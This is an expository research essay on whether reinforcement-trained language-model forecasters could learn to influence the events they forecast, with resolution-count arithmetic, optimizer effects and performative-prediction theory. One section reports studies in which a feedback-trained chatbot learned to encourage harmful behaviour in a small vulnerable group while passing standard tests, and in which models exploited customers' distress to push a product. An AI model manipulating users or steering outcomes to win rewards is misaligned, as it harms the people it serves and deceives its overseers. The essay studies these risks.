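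In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions, with eight answers to each and a reward based on the Brier score. Filters removed search results published after each question's cutoff date, so the model had to research each question as if its outcome were still open. The average gap between the model's stated probabilities and how often the events happened fell by 31%.

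FutureWorld, the live system described earlier, is the exception. Han and colleagues used it to train models with GRPO for eight days, on 500 questions a day with four answers to each. Over five days of observation, the system discarded an average of 35.65% of the questions because it found no outcome for them the next evening. If that rate held throughout, training used about 2,600 outcomes. Forecasts improved over the eight days. If people had acted on them, the four answers to each question would still have shared one outcome, which would have cancelled nearly all of the training signal to influence it.

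Even the final comparison in FutureWorld does not reward influence. Han and colleagues tested the original model and all eight daily versions on the same 500 questions on the same day, so any forecast that moved one of those events would have changed the outcome for all nine.

### Training without the outcome

Some developers train forecasters without using real outcomes. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) had another language model grade the forecaster's search, evidence and reasoning without access to the outcomes. They argue that outcomes arrive slowly and often reward lucky guesses. On live Polymarket questions, forecasts with reasoning errors matched the actual outcome about as often as forecasts without them.

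Their best model scored 0.147 on 126 Polymarket questions, compared with 0.205 for GPT-5.5 using a simpler search setup. Because the outcome never enters training, the model gets no reward for changing it, whatever the baseline. It could still learn to tailor its forecasts to the grader, which is a separate problem from influencing events.

Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, used market prices as the training target. The training set was the 512 Polymarket markets with the most trading, and the model gave 16 answers to each question. The events were unresolved, but Levy recorded each price at the time of the forecast, so the model's answers could not affect that price.

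Levy also tested how much the randomness of outcomes slows learning. A small model answered maths problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. In one version, Levy rewarded it for getting close to the true answer. In another, Levy treated the true answer as the percentage chance of an event and drew a random result, 100 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. After 512 examples, the model was right about 75% of the time with the true answers and 65% with the random results. A model rewarded only for using the correct format was right about 67.5% of the time.

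With 512 outcomes, the model did not learn even ordinary accuracy, which usually gives a much stronger training signal than influence does. Levy later noted that the experiments had used GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which probably weakened the results from random outcomes, so the comparison overstates how much damage randomness alone does.

### The smallest slope each run could reveal

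The table shows the influence slope needed for a signal-to-noise ratio of one, given each run's number of outcomes. The slopes are for a hypothetical version of each run in which the signal is present because the developer publishes one answer per question, people act on it, and the baseline doesn't depend on the outcome. As before, the event has a probability of 80%. The last column uses a spread of 0.04, close to the spread across repeated runs of a recent forecasting system.

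| Training run | Questions | Actual baseline | Outcomes | Smallest slope, spread 0.1 | Smallest slope, spread 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Resolved | Group average | 1,028 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| Afifi and colleagues | Resolved | Group average | 2,113 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Han and colleagues (FutureWorld) | Live, no readers described | Group average | About 2,600 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Thinking Machines (Mantic) | Resolved | Group average | About 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
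| *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* | Resolved | Group average | About 52,000 | 0.018 | 0.044 |
| *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* | Resolved | Group average or learned estimate | About 110,000 | 0.012 | 0.030 |
| Hypothetical large online service | Live, with users | Independent of the outcome | 1 billion | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |

The table doesn't take into account the number of answers per question. Mantic's model gave about 80,000 answers, but only 10,000 outcomes provide information about how events respond to forecasts. Extra answers help training compare forecasts, but they can weaken the influence signal. If the largest run had published one of its four answers and used the learned estimate, the smallest slope would double from 0.012 to 0.024.

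For 80% power instead of a ratio of one, each slope would have to be 2.8 times as large, or about 0.22 for FutureWorld at a spread of 0.1. Few FutureWorld questions are likely to have slopes near that.

With a billion resolutions, the hypothetical service could reveal a slope about 100 times smaller than the largest forecasting run could. Events with an 80% chance are a poor model for advertising, though. For an advertisement with a 2% chance of a click, and predictions that vary by one percentage point, the smallest detectable slope would be about 0.0004. The slope calculated earlier for advertisements close to changing place was about 0.5. If that slope held over the whole range of predictions, it would take only about 800 displays to detect. But fitting the service's predictions to clicks by supervised learning would still not reward them for causing clicks.

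### How the signal could come back

FutureWorld would need only three changes to carry an influence signal: its developers would have to publish one of the answers they train on, people would have to act on it before the event resolves, and a learned estimate or an average over other questions would have to replace the group average. With a slope of 0.01 on every question and a spread of 0.1, training would take about five and a half years to reach a ratio of one with four answers per question, or about 16 months with one answer per question. Both figures allow for the 35.65% of questions that have no outcome in time.

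Giving each answer its own outcome would also restore the signal, even with GRPO. For example, a shopping site could show different predictions to different groups of customers, or a navigation service could show them in different cities. The group average would then depend mostly on the behaviour of people who saw other predictions. With four answers, three quarters of the push to influence the outcome would remain. The accuracy term would also fall to three quarters, so the balance between them would not change.

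Treutlein and Hudson see a risk in choosing models by their scores, and that risk also depends on the models being scored on separate outcomes. If a company runs versions of a forecaster in different regions and keeps the one with the best Brier score, a version that makes events in its region more certain has an advantage. Comparing the versions on one shared set of events, as FutureWorld does, would remove that advantage.

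## Repeated questions and features shared between them

If a model had to learn separately how its forecasts affect each event, it would usually have only one outcome to learn from for each. The resolution counts so far are based on the assumption that every question adjusts the same number, which avoids this problem. A language model uses the same weights for all its questions, so what it learns from one can carry over to others, but only if the questions have something in common.

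Unless a source is named, the figures in this section are calculated using the running example's probability of 80% and spread of 0.1. The calculations assume that training keeps the influence term, that each question has one published answer, and that the baseline doesn't depend on the outcome.

### How weak pushes add up

Suppose one shared setting in the model raises or lowers every forecast. With a slope of 0.01, each resolution pushes this setting up by 0.006 on average, while chance moves it up or down by about 2.4. Over n questions, the average pushes add up to 0.006n, but the chance movements partly cancel and typically total about 2.4√n.

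| Questions | Total push | Typical total from chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 24 |
| 10,000 | 60 | 240 |
| 160,000 | 960 | 960 |
| 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 2,400 |

*Coherent Gradients* (Chatterjee, 2020) uses the same arithmetic to explain why neural networks learn general patterns when they could memorise their training examples. A network might be able to fit each of two examples equally well in a way that helps only that example or in a way that helps both. When training adds the two gradients, the shared part is twice as strong as either of the separate parts, so the network changes most in the way that helps both. With m examples whose gradients are equally long, the squared length of the total grows in proportion to m if the gradients are unrelated, and to m² if they agree. On a shared setting, the squared total of the influence pushes therefore grows in proportion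 to m², and that of the chance movements in proportion to m.

Chatterjee tested the idea on 60,000 images of handwritten digits by shuffling some of the labels. The network learned the correctly labelled images faster than the mislabelled ones, whose gradients had less in common. It also learned more slowly overall as the share of shuffled labels rose. This suggests that a network can learn from noisy outcomes, but a correct label is a much stronger signal than a push of 0.006.

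A later paper, *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (Chatterjee and Zielinski, 2022), gives an example with four training cases. Each case has one feature of its own and one that it shares with the others, and the average gradient is four times as strong on the shared feature as on each case's own feature. Chatterjee and Zielinski add that many developers use weight decay, which constantly pulls every weight toward zero, and that only strong gradient directions overcome it.

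A network can also learn more from a small group of examples when their gradients point in similar directions. In *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) trained a network to tell cars from trucks on 10,000 images and tracked four groups of 50. They made one group unusual by shifting all its images in the same direction. The network learned this group faster at a learning rate so high that training was barely stable than it did after they halved the rate, but it learned typical images more slowly. Most of this advantage disappeared when they shifted the group's images equally far in random directions. The advantage also depended on the group's gradients staying large. When they used a loss whose gradient shrinks as the network grows confident, a group of mislabelled images gained the advantage instead.

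So half a percent of the data was enough to affect what the network learned first. But the labels in that experiment were fixed, whereas a forecaster's influence is hard to detect because the outcomes depend mostly on chance.

Sharing can also be much narrower than a person would expect. Amarel, Hengartner and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization vs. Memorization in Autoregressive Deep Learning*, studied networks that predict how a fluid will move. Gradients from one family of starting conditions had almost no effect on predictions for another, even though all the flows obeyed the same equations. The gradients overlapped only when the inputs were very similar.

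A forecasting model might similarly apply what it learned about one central bank to another, but not to football. If its questions fell into 50 equally large topics and nothing carried over between them, it would need 160,000 resolutions in each topic, or 8 million in total. Language models may transfer more of what they learn than the fluid networks do, because they start with broad knowledge from text, but we don't know how widely they would apply a lesson about influence.

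### What counts as a repeat

The best repeats have the same question and a new outcome each time, like Polymarket's five-minute bitcoin contract. Questions about the monthly decisions of many similar committees would be nearly as good.

Paraphrasing a question doesn't add an independent outcome. "Will the bank cut rates in March?" and "Will rates be lower after the March meeting?" depend on the same decision. *Please Reach Out* (2026), a study of how language models refer people to mental health support, accounts for this in its error bars. It rephrased each item from two symptom questionnaires five times, then averaged the results for each symptom and based its statistics on the 42 averages, as if all the prompts about a symptom were perfectly correlated.

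Paraphrases can even make influence harder to learn. Suppose a system publishes separately sampled answers to 100 paraphrases of a question, and people respond to the average. The total training signal to influence the event is no larger than from one forecast, because there is only one event to influence. But the noise is ten times larger, so training would need 100 times as many events to learn influence. If the system gave the same answer to every paraphrase, the signal and the noise would grow by the same factor, and the 100 answers would be equivalent to one forecast.

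Most related questions fall between a paraphrase and a fresh event. The effective number of resolutions for n equally correlated outcomes is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

where r is the correlation between any two of them. With r = 0, it is n, and with r = 1, it is one. For 100 questions with a correlation of 0.5, it is 100/50.5, or about two. More questions hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r.

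Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the effect of such correlations on tests of language models. One maths test has 2,500 questions in 250 groups, each containing the same problem in different languages. The true standard error of a model's score was 1.88 times what it would have been with independent questions, so the test carries about as much information as 700 independent questions. For a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the ratio was 3.05, equivalent to about 1,000 independent questions. On another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10. These correlations are between a model's scores, not between real events, but they show how much the adjustment varies even among questions that look similarly related.

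Prediction markets produce many groups of this kind. The forecasting benchmark in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) has 72,136 yes-or-no markets but only 1,367 events, or about 53 markets per event. One event covers which people President Trump will officially meet in 2025, with a market for each person, and those outcomes are at least partly separate. Another covers which team will win a basketball championship, so one result settles every market. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a training and testing environment built from Polymarket data, treats such a group as a single event with several options.

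Separate events can also depend on a common cause. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical forecaster in September 2024 answering questions about American politics and economics in 2025. Many of the answers, such as whether the government will resume collecting student loan payments, depend on who wins the presidential election. A forecaster who assumes one winner has about an even chance of doing very well on the whole set. Training on those questions would reward whichever assumption turned out to be right, even though the forecasts had no effect on the election.

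How much this shared luck hides influence depends on how the model answers. The formula applies directly to simple averages, such as the proportion of events that happened, but the influence estimate multiplies each surprise by the forecast's random deviation. If the model decides who will win the election and then answers all 100 questions in one text, the deviations are correlated too, and the questions still count as about two. If it samples a separate answer to each question, the deviations are unrelated and most of the shared luck cancels. With outcomes correlated at 0.5, the 100 questions would then count as about 20 rather than 100, because one of the smaller noise terms contains the square of the deviation, which is never negative and so doesn't cancel.

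### Which habits get a consistent push

Even when outcomes are independent, the pushes from different questions add up only if they reinforce the same habit. A model could apply the habit "say yes more often" to every question, but the push, b(2p − 1), changes sign at 50%. If half the questions are at 80% and half at 20%, the pushes cancel, however many questions there are.

"Be more confident" means moving each forecast away from 50%. Both kinds of question push this habit in the same direction, as long as the slopes are positive.

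| Forecast | Slope | Push toward "say yes more often" | Push toward "be more confident" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | +0.01 | +0.006 | +0.006 |
| 20% | +0.01 | −0.006 | +0.006 |
| 80% | −0.01 | −0.006 | −0.006 |
| 20% | −0.01 | +0.006 | −0.006 |

Real question sets are rarely balanced. If 70% of the questions have a probability of 20% and the other 30% have a probability of 80%, the average push toward saying yes is −0.0024, so training would slightly favour saying no. This push is 40% as strong as the push toward confidence, so it would take a million resolutions, rather than 160,000, to reach a ratio of one.

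Confidence is therefore the habit that influence is more likely to reinforce, but the accuracy term affects confidence far more strongly whenever the model is over- or underconfident. GRPO's division by the standard deviation also pushes the model toward confidence, even when forecasts don't affect outcomes.

Slopes with different signs weaken both habits. Suppose 60% of questions have a slope of +0.02 and 40% have a slope of −0.02. The average slope is then 0.004, a fifth of what it would be if every slope were +0.02, so reaching a ratio of one takes 25 times as many resolutions, or a million instead of 40,000. If the split were even, the average slope would be zero and no number of resolutions would be enough.

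The sign can plausibly vary even within a single topic. In the election example, it depended on whether the readers' own candidate was ahead. A model that could distinguish the two situations could learn to be more confident in one and less confident in the other, and the pushes would add up again.

The sign of the effect can also differ between the people whose outcomes the model learns from and everyone else. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) analyses a worst case in which predictions come true among an app's existing users but defeat themselves in the wider population. Training only on the existing users would then reward a way of predicting that fails in the wider population.

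Cancellation is also a problem for anyone testing for influence. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes giving each case a random yes-or-no prediction and comparing the outcomes of the two groups, and it derives how many cases this test needs. Applied to the running example, with forecasts of 0.7 and 0.9 as the two predictions, the formula gives about 307,000 cases in each group. This agrees with the earlier count of 160,000 in total, or 80,000 in each group, because the formula requires the expected difference to be statistically significant, which takes 3.84 times as many cases as a ratio of one.

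Gower-Winter and Krempl's test pools all the cases and assumes that predictions affect them equally. They acknowledge that it can therefore detect an effect on outcomes but cannot rule one out. If half the cases had a slope of +0.3 and half −0.3, the effects would cancel and the two groups being compared would have the same average outcome.

They also tried the method on data from an online fashion shop that had placed some recommended items at random on the left, in the centre or on the right of the page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position affected clicks in the men's data (p = 0.014), but there was no sign of an effect in the women's data (p = 0.87). Even in the men's data, the effect was so small that it showed up in only about half of random samples with 100,000 cases per group.

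### When a few questions have most of the influence

If most slopes are near zero and a few are large, influence can be much easier to learn than the average slope suggests.

Suppose 2% of questions have a slope of 0.3 and the rest have a slope of zero, so the average slope is 0.006. If every question had that average slope, reaching a ratio of one would take about 444,000 resolutions. At a slope of 0.3, it takes only 178. If the model can recognise the influential questions and treat them differently, it needs about 8,900 questions in total to include 178 influential ones. The other 98% add no noise to the habit it learns on the influential questions, because it doesn't apply that habit to them.

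| Where the influence is | Questions for a ratio of one | Best forecast if the honest one is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of 0.006 on every question | 444,000 | 80.18% |
| Slope of 0.3 on 2% of questions, which the model can't recognise | 444,000 | 80.18% |
| Slope of 0.3 on 2% of questions, which the model can recognise | 8,900 | 100% on those questions, 80% on the rest |

In general, concentrating the same total influence in a recognisable fraction of the questions multiplies the number needed by that fraction, here one fiftieth. With a spread of 0.04, closer to that found in recent tests of language models, the totals would be about 56,000 if the influence is concentrated and 2.8 million if it is not.

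The last column matters as much as the count. The best Brier forecast is less than 0.2 percentage points from the event's true probability when the slope is 0.006 everywhere. If the slope is 0.3 along a straight line, the best forecast is 100%, even though publishing it raises the event's probability only from 80% to 86%. The average slope therefore doesn't indicate how quickly a model could learn the habit or how far it would then exaggerate.

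The smaller count is within the range of current training runs: Mantic's was slightly larger, although its questions had already resolved. Other runs are much smaller. Chai and colleagues used 680 questions for reinforcement learning, with five questions and four answers to each in every update. If 2% of those questions had been influential, there would have been about 14 of them, and nine out of ten updates would have contained none. (Their rewards didn't use outcomes in any case.)

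The figure of 8,900 also assumes that the model already treats the influential questions as a group. If it has to learn which group matters, chance will make many other groups look influential too. Suppose its questions fall into 50 categories of equal size, and one of them has all the influence. After 8,900 questions, chance alone would have pushed the model toward confidence on about eight of the other 49 categories at least as strongly as influence typically would on the right one. After 36,000 questions there would be about one such category, and after 80,000 probably none.

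Pretraining could shorten this search. The text used for it includes a great deal about bank runs, committees and self-fulfilling prophecies, so a language model may already represent questions whose outcomes people can influence as similar to one another. Training on bank runs could then also change its forecasts for other such events that it was never trained on.

### An experiment with a vulnerable minority

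The experiment closest to the uneven case involves chatbots rather than forecasts. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model trained to please its users would learn to manipulate the few who rewarded manipulation.

The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta that had already had safety training. In most of the experiments, another copy of the model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers collected new conversations and trained the chatbot on the highest-rated one-sixteenth as good examples and the lowest-rated one-sixteenth as bad ones. They then repeated the process with the updated chatbot. The opening situations were new each time, so the chatbot could not succeed by memorising individual users.

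In the setting that tested targeting, simulated users came to a therapy chatbot with problems such as gambling, drinking or violent urges. Most preferred responsible advice. The others, whom Williams and colleagues call gameable, gave higher ratings to replies that encouraged the harmful behaviour. The chatbot saw a short profile of each user, with hints that the gameable ones were gullible or too dependent on it.

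Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and still treated nearly everyone else appropriately. Encouraging such behaviour in all users would have lowered its average rating, so training consistently rewarded the habit only when it was selective. The trained chatbot scored about the same as the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

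How the researchers selected examples may have helped. If they ranked all the conversations together and every gameable user's conversation reached the top sixteenth, those users, 2% of the total, would have supplied about a third of the good examples. Ordinary averaging would not have increased their share this way.

Williams and colleagues also varied the clue that identified gameable users, who made up half of all users. In one version, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The chatbot learned to target users who liked red faster than it had learned to target gullible ones. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the original model more careful. A clue therefore doesn't need to be related to influence, as long as it reliably separates the groups.

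In another version, the openings were identical, so the chatbot could identify gameable users only from how they responded during the conversation. It made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with other users. When the openings differed only subtly, it had trouble telling the groups apart after one message but not after two.

These results support the part of the uneven case that seemed most doubtful, that a model can learn in training to recognize a small group and develop a separate habit for it. They provide little evidence about whether this could happen with forecasts, where the reward is much noisier. Williams and colleagues removed much of the randomness by calculating each rating as an average over the scores the simulated user might have given. A forecaster sees only whether the event happened. In the uneven example,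 publishing 90% instead of 70% on an influential question changes the event's probability by 6 percentage points, so most outcomes would have been the same either way. The chatbot's reply could also change a user's rating directly, whereas a forecast has to lead people to act first.

Another limitation is that Williams and colleagues used simulated users, partly because repeatedly deploying such chatbots to real people would have been expensive and could have been unethical. They argue that their results matter as long as a small minority of real users would reward harmful replies.

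Later work has tested parts of this with newer models and real people. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models as a company's customer assistant, with instructions to promote an option that they would not otherwise have recommended. Twelve of the models used a customer's distress or money troubles to promote it. Among the nine open models, saying that money was tight raised the share of such replies by 10.4 percentage points compared with saying that money was not an issue, and mentioning anxiety raised it by 6.7 points. Customers who said they knew little about the subject were slightly less likely to get such replies. GPT-6.1-sol, an OpenAI model, promoted the company's option in at most 2.1% of replies.

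Jiang and colleagues gave the models a goal in their instructions but did not train them to pursue it, so the experiment doesn't show what models would learn from rewards. It does suggest that many models can already recognise and use signs of vulnerability, which would leave them less to learn in training.

Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment on real people by Sabour and colleagues, in which advisers based on GPT-4o had a hidden objective. The odds that participants chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measured changes in people's beliefs and behaviour after conversations about public policy, finance and health in the US, the UK and India. Both experiments tested how models can influence people, but neither trained a model on the results.

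Training on feedback from a few users can change how a model responds to others. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users was enough to make a model repeat false information to other users. Similarly, a habit that a forecasting model learned on a few questions where its forecasts affect the outcome could spread to questions where they don't. On those questions, the habit would only make the forecasts worse, so the accuracy term would work against it.

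Recommendation systems come closer to combining small effects with very many outcomes. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a video recommender trained by reinforcement learning on real users' reactions. In online tests, this training raised watch time by 0.61% and time spent in the app by 0.30%. Rewards collected across a whole service can produce gains that small, but the recommender's developers wanted people to watch more, so influence was the purpose of the training.

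## Whether the push accumulates or washes out

The resolution counts left out the accuracy term's pull on the forecast, and the calculation of the best-scoring forecast left out chance. In real training, each update contains a tiny push, a lot of noise and, once the forecast has moved away from the truth, a pull back toward it. The forecast's final value depends on how these combine over thousands of updates.

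Figures without a named source are calculations from the running example, which has an honest forecast of 80%, a slope of 0.01 and a spread of 0.1. They assume one published answer per question, independent outcomes, and a baseline that doesn't depend on the outcome. The last assumption matters because using a group average as the baseline would cancel nearly all of the push.

### Two expectations

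One common expectation is that a model will learn any behaviour whose score improves steadily as the model does more of it. The running example fits this description, because the expected Brier reward rises smoothly from a forecast of 80% to one of 80.31%. Gradient training also responds to any slope, however small. The push is therefore present on average in every update, and its effect should emerge over enough outcomes.

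On the opposite view, training by small local steps may not find a behaviour even if it would improve the score. If a developer tried thousands of versions of a model at random and kept the best scorer, the winner would tend to be one whose influence on events improved its score. A gradient update adjusts the current model along the slope that the training formula computes, without comparing finished models. If that formula leaves out the forecast's effect on events, more training won't add that effect to the slope.

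*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses terms that help separate these claims. An incentive is *present* if the behaviour would improve the score. It is *revealed* if the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. It is *pursued* if the learner behaves that way. A revealed incentive can go unpursued because the learner has too little data or is unlucky.

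An incentive to influence events can exist without training revealing it, which people overlook when they expect a model to learn every small advantage. Supervised fitting doesn't reveal the incentive, but training on sampled rewards with a suitable baseline does. How far the model then pursues it remains an open question.

### Drift, wandering and the pull back

Suppose each resolution moves the model's average forecast by the estimated gradient times a small step size. Without the accuracy term, the steady drift from the pushes would take 216,000 resolutions to become as large as the random movement, whatever the step size.

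But with a step size of 0.001, the pushes would by then have added up to 1.3, or 130 percentage points, which is more than any forecast can rise. The accuracy term must therefore dominate long before the drift can be distinguished from the wandering.

When the forecast is x above 80%, the average gradient is

0.006 − 1.96x.

This is zero at x = 0.003. Below that point the forecast rises on average, and above it the forecast falls, so a steady push shifts the forecast slightly but does not accumulate, however long it lasts.

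At a step size of 0.001, the forecast covers 95% of the distance to this offset within about 1,500 resolutions. Its scatter also levels off, because the accuracy term keeps correcting the deviations that noise causes. The forecast is then 0.3 percentage points too high on average but typically 4.4 points away from that average. It is above 80% about 53% of the time, compared with 50% without influence.

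So the push accumulates only briefly, and noise then hides the result. The scatter also raises the expected Brier loss by about 0.002, more than 200 times as much as the best possible distortion would lower it.

These figures all use a spread of 0.1. With a spread of 0.04, closer to what was measured in recent models, the offset is the same but the scatter is nearly 10 points.

### Smaller steps and averaging

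Smaller steps reduce the scatter but not the offset.

| Step size | Average offset | Typical scatter | Resolutions to cover 95% of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.3 points | 4.4 points | 1,500 |
| 0.0001 | 0.3 points | 1.4 points | 15,000 |
| 0.00001 | 0.3 points | 0.4 points | 150,000 |
| 0.000005 | 0.3 points | 0.3 points | 310,000 |

Developers often shrink the step during training. If the step falls in inverse proportion to the number of resolutions so far, the forecast can become a running average of all outcomes so far. Its scatter then falls to the size of the offset after 216,000 resolutions. Keeping the step at 0.001 and averaging the forecasts from the whole run takes the same number of resolutions. Neither method needs fewer resolutions than the original count, because the noise comes from the outcomes and each outcome can only be averaged in once.

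If the step size shrinks too fast, the forecast stops moving before it reaches its resting point. With a step size that starts at 0.001 and halves every 100 resolutions, the forecast covers only about a third of the distance, even in an endless run. This limits ordinary learning as much as it limits influence.

With sampled rewards, more careful training brings the forecast closer to 80.31% rather than 80%, because averaging removes the noise but not the push.

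### When nothing pulls back

The accuracy term doesn't oppose influence that comes through the wording of a published explanation. Suppose we could measure how strongly an explanation encourages readers to act, on a scale where one unit raises the event's probability by 1 percentage point, and that the model's answers vary with a standard deviation of 0.1. The push is again 0.006, and the noise is 2.4.

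The drift now has no resting point. At a step size of 0.001, the drift and the wandering are each about one unit after 160,000 resolutions. After 1.6 million resolutions, the drift is 9.6 units and the wandering about 3. By then the wording would have raised the event's probability from 80% to nearly 90%, even if the push hadn't grown along the way. The 0.3-point distortion of the number raises that probability by only 0.003 points.

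At 500 a day, 1.6 million resolutions would take almost nine years. An online service that scored a billion predictions a year would score that many in less than a day. The straight-line scale would eventually fail, because wording can't keep getting more persuasive forever.

### Retraining on outcomes that forecasts have shifted

Supervised retraining creates a feedback loop, because each round fits the model to outcomes that the previous forecasts affected. But the training signal has no term for the forecasts' influence on those outcomes, so there is no such term to accumulate across rounds.

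Suppose the fixed point is 80% but the system publishes 90%. With a slope of 0.01, the event's probability becomes 80.1%. A developer with plenty of outcomes refits the model to 80.1%, which shrinks the error from 10 points to 0.1 points. Each round multiplies the error by the slope, so publishing 80.1% makes the probability 80.001% and the next refit leaves an error of 0.001 points.

| Slope | Error after 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 5 rounds |
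|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 points | 0.001 points | Practically zero |
| 0.5 | 5 points | 2.5 points | 0.3 points |
| −0.5 | −5 points | 2.5 points | −0.3 points |
| 0.9 | 9 points | 8.1 points | 5.9 points |
| 1.1 | 11 points | 12.1 points | 16.1 points |

When the slope is small, the feedback fades almost immediately. With 10,000 outcomes per round, the measured frequency of the event has a standard error of 0.4 percentage points, four times the error that influence leaves after the first round.

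The loop can also amplify a change from outside. If news raises the event's probability by 1 point, the next forecast rises too, which adds another 0.01 points, then 0.0001, and so on, for a total of 1.0101 points. At a slope of 0.9, the same news would eventually add 10 points.

Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues prove a more general version in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a model stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces. For a single forecast, this is a fixed point. Retraining converges to the stable model if the data respond weakly enough to the deployed model. How weak the response must be depends on the curvature of the loss. For the Brier score applied directly to a forecast, the condition is a slope of less than 1 in absolute value.

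Their theorems also cover developers who update the model a little at a time. One method publishes a new model after every data point, and the other collects many data points before publishing. Below the threshold, both converge. Like the drift model above, the bound for the first method combines a pull toward a stable point with a noise term proportional to the square of the step size, but here that point is the fixed point itself. In the running example, with supervised updates and a step size of 0.001, the forecast would scatter by about 1.3 points around exactly 80%.

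In simulations, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found that publishing after every data point worked better when the data responded weakly, and waiting worked better when they responded strongly. In one simulation, applicants altered their details in response to a bank's credit-scoring model. Frequent publishing worked better at a sensitivity of 0.001, which is inside the guaranteed range, while waiting worked much better at 100, which is far outside it.

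Their simplest example shows that influence isn't always rewarded, even when a learner accounts for it. The model forecasts a number, and publishing a higher forecast raises the number's average but leaves its variability the same. Moving the average makes the number no easier to predict, so under squared error the stable forecast is also the best-scoring one. Yes-or-no events are different because their uncertainty depends on their probability.

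These guarantees don't carry over directly to language models because they require a bowl-shaped loss with a definite minimum. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that without enough curvature, repeated gradient descent can fail to converge even when the influence is arbitrarily weak. Li and Wai (2024), in *Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss*, drop the bowl assumption and prove the weaker result that training that publishes after every update converges, on average, to a point that is only approximately stable. The remaining bias is proportional to the noise in the gradient and to how strongly the data respond, and collecting more data between publications reduces it. The gradient at such a point is small but not necessarily zero, according to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026).

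A stable forecast can also score poorly. *When Predictions Shape Reality* warns that an algorithm can settle at a stable point that is far from the best one, or even at the worst. For example, if forecasts of 5% and 70% for a bank run would each be accurate once published, with a tipping point at 40%, a system that starts at 50% and retrains on outcomes will end at 70%. Its expected Brier loss there is 0.21, compared with less than 0.05 at 5%. Supervised retraining follows the feedback from its starting point and doesn't seek out an event that is easier to predict.

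In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson warn that even training without the influence term isn't completely safe, because a capable predictor might still steer outcomes to find a forecast that comes true.

### What the optimizer does to a small push

In the calculations so far, one number moves by a fixed multiple of its gradient. Language model developers mostly use Adam, an optimizer that divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the typical size of that gradient.

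Adam magnifies a weak push only if the push is steady relative to the noise. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, give a rough formula for the ratio that Adam uses. If a gradient has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the ratio is about |μ|/√(μ² + σ²). A small gradient that never varies gives a ratio of 1, so it moves its weight as fast as a large one would. With the running example's push of 0.006 and noise of 2.8, the ratio is about 0.002.

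Adam therefore helps small pushes only when they are consistent. The average movement toward influence is about 0.2% of the learning rate per update, while a typical single update is about 23% of it, in a random direction. Adam scales the push and the noise together, so the count of 216,000 resolutions stays roughly the same.

Limiting large gradients can matter more. At an honest forecast of 80%, the rare outcomes produce the largest estimates. In the earlier two-forecast example, the estimates were +1.6, −6.4, −0.8 and +3.2, and without influence they averaged zero. Capping each estimate at 3 in either direction would change that average to +0.32. This pull toward certainty is more than 50 times as strong as the influence term, and it would appear even if nobody read the forecasts. Developers usually limit the gradient of a whole batch, which is less lopsided than individual estimates,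 so the real distortion should be smaller.

Weight decay pulls weights toward zero at every step, which could in principle erase a weak push. Han and colleagues trained the FutureWorld runs with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, at a learning rate of one millionth and a decay setting of 0.01. For a weight of 0.01, a typical size, each step's decay is 0.01% of the learning rate. If that weight's gradient had the same signal-to-noise ratio as the forecast's, its average push would be about 20 times larger than the decay. With a decay setting of 0.1, the push would be only about twice the decay.

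A penalty for departing from the starting model has a much stronger effect. Developers who use one usually subtract a multiple of the KL divergence, which measures how much the model's answers have changed. For bell-shaped forecasts with a fixed spread, this penalty grows with the square of the change in the average forecast. With a multiplier of 0.01, its pull on the average forecast is about half as strong as the accuracy term's. If the starting model's average forecast was 80%, the penalty shrinks the offset from 0.3 to 0.2 points.

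If the starting model was wrong, the penalty also preserves some of its error. A model that began at 75% would settle at about 78.5%, so the penalty would distort the forecast several times more than influence would.

In the persuasive wording example, the same penalty is the only thing that opposes the drift, which would otherwise continue steadily. A multiplier of 0.01 would stop the drift after it had raised the event's probability by only 0.006 points, assuming the penalty is as sensitive to changes in wording as to changes in the number. Some developers don't use a penalty, however. Miahi and Belilovsky left it out of their experiments, following other recent work.

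### Rounding

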